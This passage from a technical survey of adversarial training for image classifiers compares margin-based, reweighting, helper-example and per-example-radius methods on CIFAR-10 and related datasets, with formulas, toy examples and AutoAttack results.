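Their experiment with a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 points to a problem other than conflicting labels, which would have made the training images hard to fit. They trained the network at fixed radii of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 and attacked each version at 0.01. Accuracy on the training images was above 99% every time, but accuracy on test images fell from 69.79% to 69.06% and then 66.04% as the radius grew.

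AutoAttack results for a similar method add to the doubts about Cheng and colleagues' robustness figures. Croce and Hein tested two networks trained with Bilateral Adversarial Training, a method with similarly high reported robustness. AutoAttack lowered the networks' robust accuracy from 58.6% to 29.35% and from 66.9% to 26.93%.

### Maximising the margin

Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training treats the distance to the decision boundary as the quantity to optimise. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, define the margin d_θ(x, y) as the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong, which is zero for an image it already misclassifies. Their objective is

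$$\min_\theta\ \sum_{i\,\text{correct}}\max\{0,\;d_{\max}-d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\}\;+\;\beta\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}L(f_\theta(x_j),y_j).$$

A correctly classified image adds to the first sum until its margin reaches the threshold d_max. Moving the boundary further away does not reduce that image's loss any more. Misclassified images add an ordinary classification loss, weighted by β.

In the example with a dog at 0 and a cat at 1.5, suppose the boundary lies at m, between the two. The margins are m and 1.5 − m. If d_max = 1, the first sum is 0.5 for every m between 0.5 and 1, because moving the boundary adds as much to one margin as it takes from the other. Some loss remains, as in ordinary adversarial training, but all these boundaries classify both unperturbed animals correctly. If d_max = 0.7, any boundary between 0.7 and 0.8 reduces the sum to zero.

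The margin depends on the network weights in a complicated way, so it is not obvious how to increase it by gradient descent. Ding and colleagues prove that lowering the loss at the smallest successful perturbation is enough. This perturbation moves the example to the decision boundary. Once the loss at that point falls, the classifier labels it correctly, and an attacker needs a larger perturbation to cause an error.

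MMA runs PGD at an initial radius and then searches along the line from the original image to the perturbed one for the point where the prediction changes. The network trains on cross-entropy at that point. Ding and colleagues added the ordinary loss on clean images with a weight of one third, because without it the loss became so flat around each image that the boundary was hard to find with PGD.

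They also explain how a fixed radius can fail. If the radius ε is smaller than an image's current margin, a successful training step raises a lower bound on that margin. If ε is larger, the step lowers the loss at a point beyond the boundary, and the boundary can move toward the image or away from it. To check this, they tracked the ℓ2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. After training at a fixed radius of 2.5, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training with d_max = 3.

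The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results in the ℓ∞ norm, with radii and thresholds in colour steps. An image counts as robust only if it survives both repeated PGD attacks and perturbations computed on the other networks in the study.

| Training | Clean | Robust at 8 | Robust at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius 8 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% |
| Fixed radius 16 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% |
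| Fixed radius 24 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% |
| Radius growing from 0 to 24 | 58.36% | 41.13% | 23.76% |
| MMA, threshold 12 | 88.59% | 43.42% | 11.45% |
| MMA, threshold 32 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% |

MMA is much less sensitive to its threshold than ordinary adversarial training is to its radius. Raising the threshold from 12 to 32 steps lowers clean accuracy by 4.2 points, while doubling the fixed radius from 8 to 16 lowers it by 16.3 points.

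The reported robustness in the ℓ∞ norm was too high. Croce and Hein measured 41.44% accuracy under AutoAttack for the network with a threshold of 32, compared with the reported 47.18%. Accuracy was 50.12% under the self-adjusting version of PGD that maximises cross-entropy, but 41.74% under the version that targets each wrong class with a score-difference loss, so the original attacks had missed errors by maximising the wrong loss. The TRADES network, with almost the same clean accuracy, kept 53.08% at a radius of 0.031. For an MMA network trained for ℓ2 robustness, AutoAttack at a radius of 0.5 lowered the reported accuracy by only 0.09 points, to 66.09%.

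### Margins larger than necessary

A radius of 8 steps requires the boundary to be more than 8 steps from each image, but training may push it much further. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training increases the margin along certain attack directions more than is warranted, which they blame for some of the lost accuracy. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) confirms that the margins are excessive and uses a teacher network to keep them moderate.

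The remedy of Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, Helper-based Adversarial Training (HAT), adds a training image beyond each perturbed one. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) gives the formula

$$x^{\text{helper}}=x+2\,(x'-x),$$

where x′ is the perturbed image that PGD finds. If PGD raises a red value from 120 to 128, the helper image has 136. A normally trained network supplies the helper's label, which is usually wrong for what the photograph shows. HAT adds the loss on these helpers to the TRADES loss, so the boundary has to pass somewhere between the perturbed image and the helper.

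Helpers can preserve clean accuracy even when balls overlap. With a dog at 0, a cat at 1.5 and ε = 1, ordinary adversarial training makes the simple step classifier completely flat. The dog's helper lies at 2 with the label "cat", and the cat's helper lies at −0.5 with the label "dog". If the helpers have weight γ, the average loss is

$$\log\big(1+e^{k/4}\big)+\gamma\log\big(1+e^{-5k/4}\big),$$

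where k is the steepness. The slope at k = 0 is (1 − 5γ)/8, so the classifier stays flat only if γ is at most 0.2. With γ = 0.5, the best steepness is about 1, and each unperturbed animal gets a probability of about 68% for its own class. The conflict between 0.5 and 1 is still there. The helpers simply outweigh it. (The calculation uses the ordinary adversarial loss in place of the TRADES loss.)

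Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's code repository, *Helper-based Adversarial Training* (HAT), lists 84.90% clean and 49.08% robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained with HAT on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without extra data. In other papers, ordinary adversarial training of the same architecture gives 82.9% to 84.1% clean accuracy and 46.7% to 48.0% robust accuracy. HAT is slightly better on both measures, but different training recipes could explain gaps this small.

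### More weight for examples near the boundary

Some researchers draw the opposite conclusion and give examples near the boundary more influence. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a divided field in which MMA and HAT relax the demands on these examples, while GAIRAT and MAIL increase their weight in the loss because the classifier is most likely to fail on them. *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training* (Ge, 2023) explains that GAIRAT bases each weight on an approximate distance to the class boundary. MAIL uses differences between predicted probabilities. If a network gives a dog photograph a probability of 66.5% for dog and 24.5% for cat, the photograph's margin is 0.42, and one with a smaller margin gets a larger weight.

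Shrinking a radius can remove a label conflict between two examples, whereas reweighting them only changes how they divide the available probability.

Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, use the same probability margin as MAIL, but to set the radius:

$$\varepsilon_i=\varepsilon\,e^{\alpha m_i},\qquad m_i=p_y(x_i)-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(x_i).$$

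With ε = 8 steps and α = 0.58, their setting for ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a photograph with a margin of 0.42 gets a radius of 10.2 steps. Radii can range from 4.5 steps for a confident mistake to 14.3 for a confident correct answer. The rule requires no search and gives even misclassified images a substantial perturbation.

The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 for a WideResNet-34-10.

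| Method | Examples near the boundary get | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | the same radius and weight | 86.21% | 56.12% | 51.92% |
| MMA | a radius equal to their margin | 86.29% | 57.12% | 44.52% |
| GAIRAT | more weight | 85.41% | 60.76% | 42.29% |
| MAIL | more weight | 86.81% | 60.49% | 47.11% |
| Margin-weighted radius | a smaller radius | 86.82% | 59.18% | 54.16% |

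GAIRAT has the highest accuracy under PGD but the lowest under AutoAttack, a drop of 18.5 points. Accuracy drops by 13.4 points for MAIL and 12.6 for MMA, compared with 4.2 for ordinary adversarial training. Much of the apparent benefit of extra weight is therefore false robustness. Every method in the table uses the same architecture, so architecture can't explain MMA's poor result.

The margin-weighted radius is the only change here that improves on ordinary training under AutoAttack. It gained 2.2 points of robust accuracy and 0.6 points of clean accuracy. With a ResNet-18, robust accuracy rose by 2.0 points and clean accuracy fell by 0.3. The training schedule may contribute to these gains, because the network trains at a fixed radius of 4/255 for the first 80 of 110 passes before switching to individual radii. Ding and colleagues found that gradually increasing the radius to 8/255 changed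 clean and robust accuracy by only about half a point, but their networks spent a smaller share of training at small radii.

Wang and colleagues collected CIFAR-100 results for a ResNet-18 that show a trade-off for both kinds of method. MMA has 60.60% clean accuracy and 18.40% accuracy under AutoAttack, GAIRAT has 58.43% and 17.54%, MAIL has 60.74% and 22.44%, and HAT has 59.19% and 23.75%. Ordinary adversarial training reached 56.56% and 25.02% in their own experiments. Compared with this baseline, all four methods gain clean accuracy and lose robustness, with HAT losing the least robustness.

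MART, a variant of adversarial training from 2020, also concentrates on difficult images. It multiplies its penalty for changed predictions by 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives the correct class on the unperturbed image. An image with a probability of 40% therefore gets six times the weight of one with 90%. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues on CIFAR-10, MART lowered clean accuracy from 82.92% to 77.93%, while accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.70%, almost the same as with ordinary adversarial training. MART also changes the loss on perturbed images, so the weighting may not be the only cause of these results.

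### Regions other than balls

A training region does not have to be a ball. In their 2020 paper, Kim, Parviainen and Malde restrict the attacker to inputs that are within ε of an example and also closer to it than to any other example. The second condition defines the example's Voronoi cell. In the ℓ2 norm, the cell around x ends halfway to each neighbour x_j, so it contains the inputs x′ with

$$(x_j-x)\cdot(x'-x)\le \tfrac12\|x_j-x\|^2\quad\text{for every } j.$$

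For the dog at 0 and the cat at 1.5 with ε = 1, the dog's region runs from −1 to 0.75 and the cat's from 0.75 to 2.5. A classifier that switches at 0.75 classifies both regions correctly, apart from the tie at the boundary. The nearest-neighbour classifier does the same for any training set without identical images.

Touching balls are a bigger problem for cross-entropy. A neural network's probabilities change continuously, so they are almost the same just to the left and right of 0.75. The guaranteed probabilities of the dog and the cat therefore still cannot add up to more than 1, and the lowest loss is still ln 2. Per-example radii that make two balls touch have the same problem. The loss can get close to zero only if there is a gap between the balls.

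For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Voronoi cells would not remove any conflicts between classes, because none exist. Training images with different labels are at least 54/255 apart, so any input within 8/255 of one image is at least 46/255 from every image of another class.

*Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Huang, Menkovski and colleagues, 2021) tries to exclude perturbations that change what the image shows, even where no other training image is nearby. Huang and colleagues imagine an oracle that gives the correct label for every possible image. They split the adversarial loss by whether the perturbation changes the oracle's label, and argue that perturbations that change it act as label noise.

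Huang and colleagues also define a calibrated robust error, which counts a prediction as wrong only if it differs from the oracle's label at the perturbed input. If the true boundary between the dog and the cat is at 0.75, a classifier that switches exactly there has zero calibrated error at ε = 1, although ordinary robust error counts both animals as failures. They prove that the calibrated error is never smaller than the ordinary one, but they assume that the classifier's boundary does not coincide with the oracle's, which excludes the perfect classifier in this example.

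No such oracle exists, so a second network produces a mask M with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel value, and training uses

$$x^{\text{cal}}=x+M\odot\delta,$$

where ⊙ multiplies the entries one by one. With a mask value of 0.25, a change of 8 steps shrinks to 2. The mask network learns to keep the classifier's output close to its output on the fully perturbed image while also keeping the original label likely. On MNIST, the masks reduce changes to the digit and leave changes to the background mostly intact, which is what an oracle would probably favour.

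A weight β₁ determines how strongly the mask protects the label. For a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, one version with β₁ = 0.3 raised clean accuracy from 83.0% to 88.1%, but accuracy under 100-step PGD fell from 51.9% to 50.1%. With β₁ = 0.05, the same version reached 84.2% clean accuracy and 54.5% under PGD. Under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, the β₁ = 0.05 setting was 1.2 points more accurate than ordinary adversarial training. These results are good, but the main comparison omits the full AutoAttack, which has exposed the largest errors in this group of methods.

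### Weaker perturbations near the boundary

Wang and colleagues tested how much the perturbations of boundary examples matter. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation radius of 8/255 and defined a boundary example as an image that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack of only 0.8 colour steps. Reducing the training radius of these images to 0.8 steps or to zero barely changed robust accuracy, and an appropriately small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Reducing the radius of all other correctly classified images sharply lowered robust accuracy.

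They attribute the result to a mismatch between changes in the image and in the network's internal representation. A simpler explanation is that an image with a margin below 0.8 steps will usually fail an 8-step attack anyway, so the network loses little robustness when it stops training against that attack. The two groups may also differ greatly in size. Reducing the radius for an equally large random group of other images would have made the comparison more informative.

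Their full method, Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT), combines weaker perturbations for boundary examples with a new consistency term. For each photograph, it makes two altered copies, for example by shifting or mirroring, and perturbs both. It then blends the perturbed copies and trains the network to match its prediction for the blend to its predictions for the unperturbed copies, averaged in the same proportions. If the network gives the unperturbed copies 90% and 70% for dog, the target for an equal blend is 80%.

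This target is a soft label, so better results with RAAT need not come from the smaller radii. The table compares RAAT with ordinary adversarial training and with an earlier consistency method, Cons-AT, which uses the full radius for every image. All results are for a ResNet-18 at 8/255, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Clean, ordinary | Clean, Cons-AT | Clean, RAAT | AutoAttack, ordinary | AutoAttack, Cons-AT | AutoAttack, RAAT |
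|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.92% | 83.42% | 83.69% | 46.74% | 47.72% | 47.94% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.56% | 58.53% | 58.53% | 25.02% | 25.39% | 25.65% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 46.32% | 46.54% | 46.77% | 17.07% | 17.60% | 17.88% |

RAAT improves on ordinary training in every column, by 0.5 to 2.0 points. Its advantage over Cons-AT is at most 0.3 points, about as large as the variation between runs. The smaller radii therefore seem to add little to consistency training.

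Wang and colleagues also added RAAT to ReBAT, a stronger method from 2023. On CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, the combination has 82.76% clean accuracy and 51.65% accuracy under AutoAttack. ReBAT alone has 82.09% and 50.72%, and RPAT, a 2025 method that encourages predictions to change smoothly as the perturbation grows, has 82.27% and 50.75%. All three are more than ten points below the clean accuracy of normal training.

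Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, set a radius for each class when some classes have far more training images than others. They give rare classes larger radii than common ones, because a network trained on such data tends to favour the common classes.

The earlier example of two normal distributions, with 80% dogs around −2 and 20% cats around 2, shows the effect. If ε_d is the dogs' radius and ε_c the cats', adversarial training puts the boundary at

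$$t=\frac{\varepsilon_d-\varepsilon_c}{2}+\frac{\ln 4}{4-\varepsilon_d-\varepsilon_c}.$$

With a radius of 0.5 for both, t is 0.462 and the classifier gets 93.8% of unperturbed cats right, compared with 99.3% of dogs. Radii of about 0.04 for dogs and 0.96 for cats move the boundary to 0, where both classes reach 97.7%. Overall clean accuracy falls from 98.2% to 97.7%, because dogs are more common. These radii correct an imbalance between the classes and don't depend on how close individual examples are.

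### What a successful attack proves

IAAT, Customized Adversarial Training and MMA all use the current network to find the radius for each example. Balaji and colleagues interpret a small radius as a sign that another class lies close to the image. But a successful attack shows only that the network misclassifies a point near the image, which can happen for other reasons.

The need for a warm-up shows this. Without one, the radii shrink at the start of training because the network's predictions are still close to random, even though the photographs don't change during training.

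The failed run of Ding and colleagues is more striking. Clean accuracy was 10.90% at a fixed radius of 24/255, roughly what guessing would achieve. The failure came from the way the network was learning. The stored training images had no conflicts at that radius, because the balls around differently labelled CIFAR-10 images first touch at 27/255. When the radius grew gradually to 24/255, clean accuracy was 58.36%.

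The boundary examples of Wang and colleagues support the same conclusion. An attack that needs only 0.8 colour steps makes a change too small for an ordinary image file to store, so the image's true class cannot plausibly change within that distance unless the photograph was already ambiguous. Lee and Chung also found that a larger network can learn most of the images that a small one consistently gets wrong under attack. A radius based on the small network would therefore be too small for many of these images.

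Adaptive radii can preserve a badly placed boundary. Suppose a dog is at 0, a cat is at 1.5, and the network switches from "dog" to "cat" at 0.3. Attacks then limit the dog's radius to about 0.3 and let the cat's grow to about 1.2. The two balls meet at the misplaced boundary, and training within them does little to move it to the middle.

A failed attack can also be misleading. In the MNIST experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, robust classifiers kept their original prediction on perturbed images that people saw as a different digit. IAAT would enlarge the ball after such a failure, even though the label no longer fits part of it. The mask in Calibrated Adversarial Training has a similar weakness, because it depends on the classifier's own predictions to determine whether the label still fits.

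Balaji and colleagues offer some direct evidence for their interpretation. In their figures, images with small radii look ambiguous, and many resemble another class after a perturbation of 16 steps, while images with large radii stay recognisable. But these are selected pictures, the perturbation is twice the standard radius, and nobody measured how often independent viewers would label the perturbed images differently.

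The gain in clean accuracy does not settle the question either, because a smaller radius makes an image easier to fit whether the difficulty comes from another class inside its ball, a network that is too small, or an unusual photograph. A useful control would be to train with the same radii shuffled at random among the images. If clean accuracy rose just as much, the benefit would come from using smaller perturbations on some images, regardless of whether those images are near another class.
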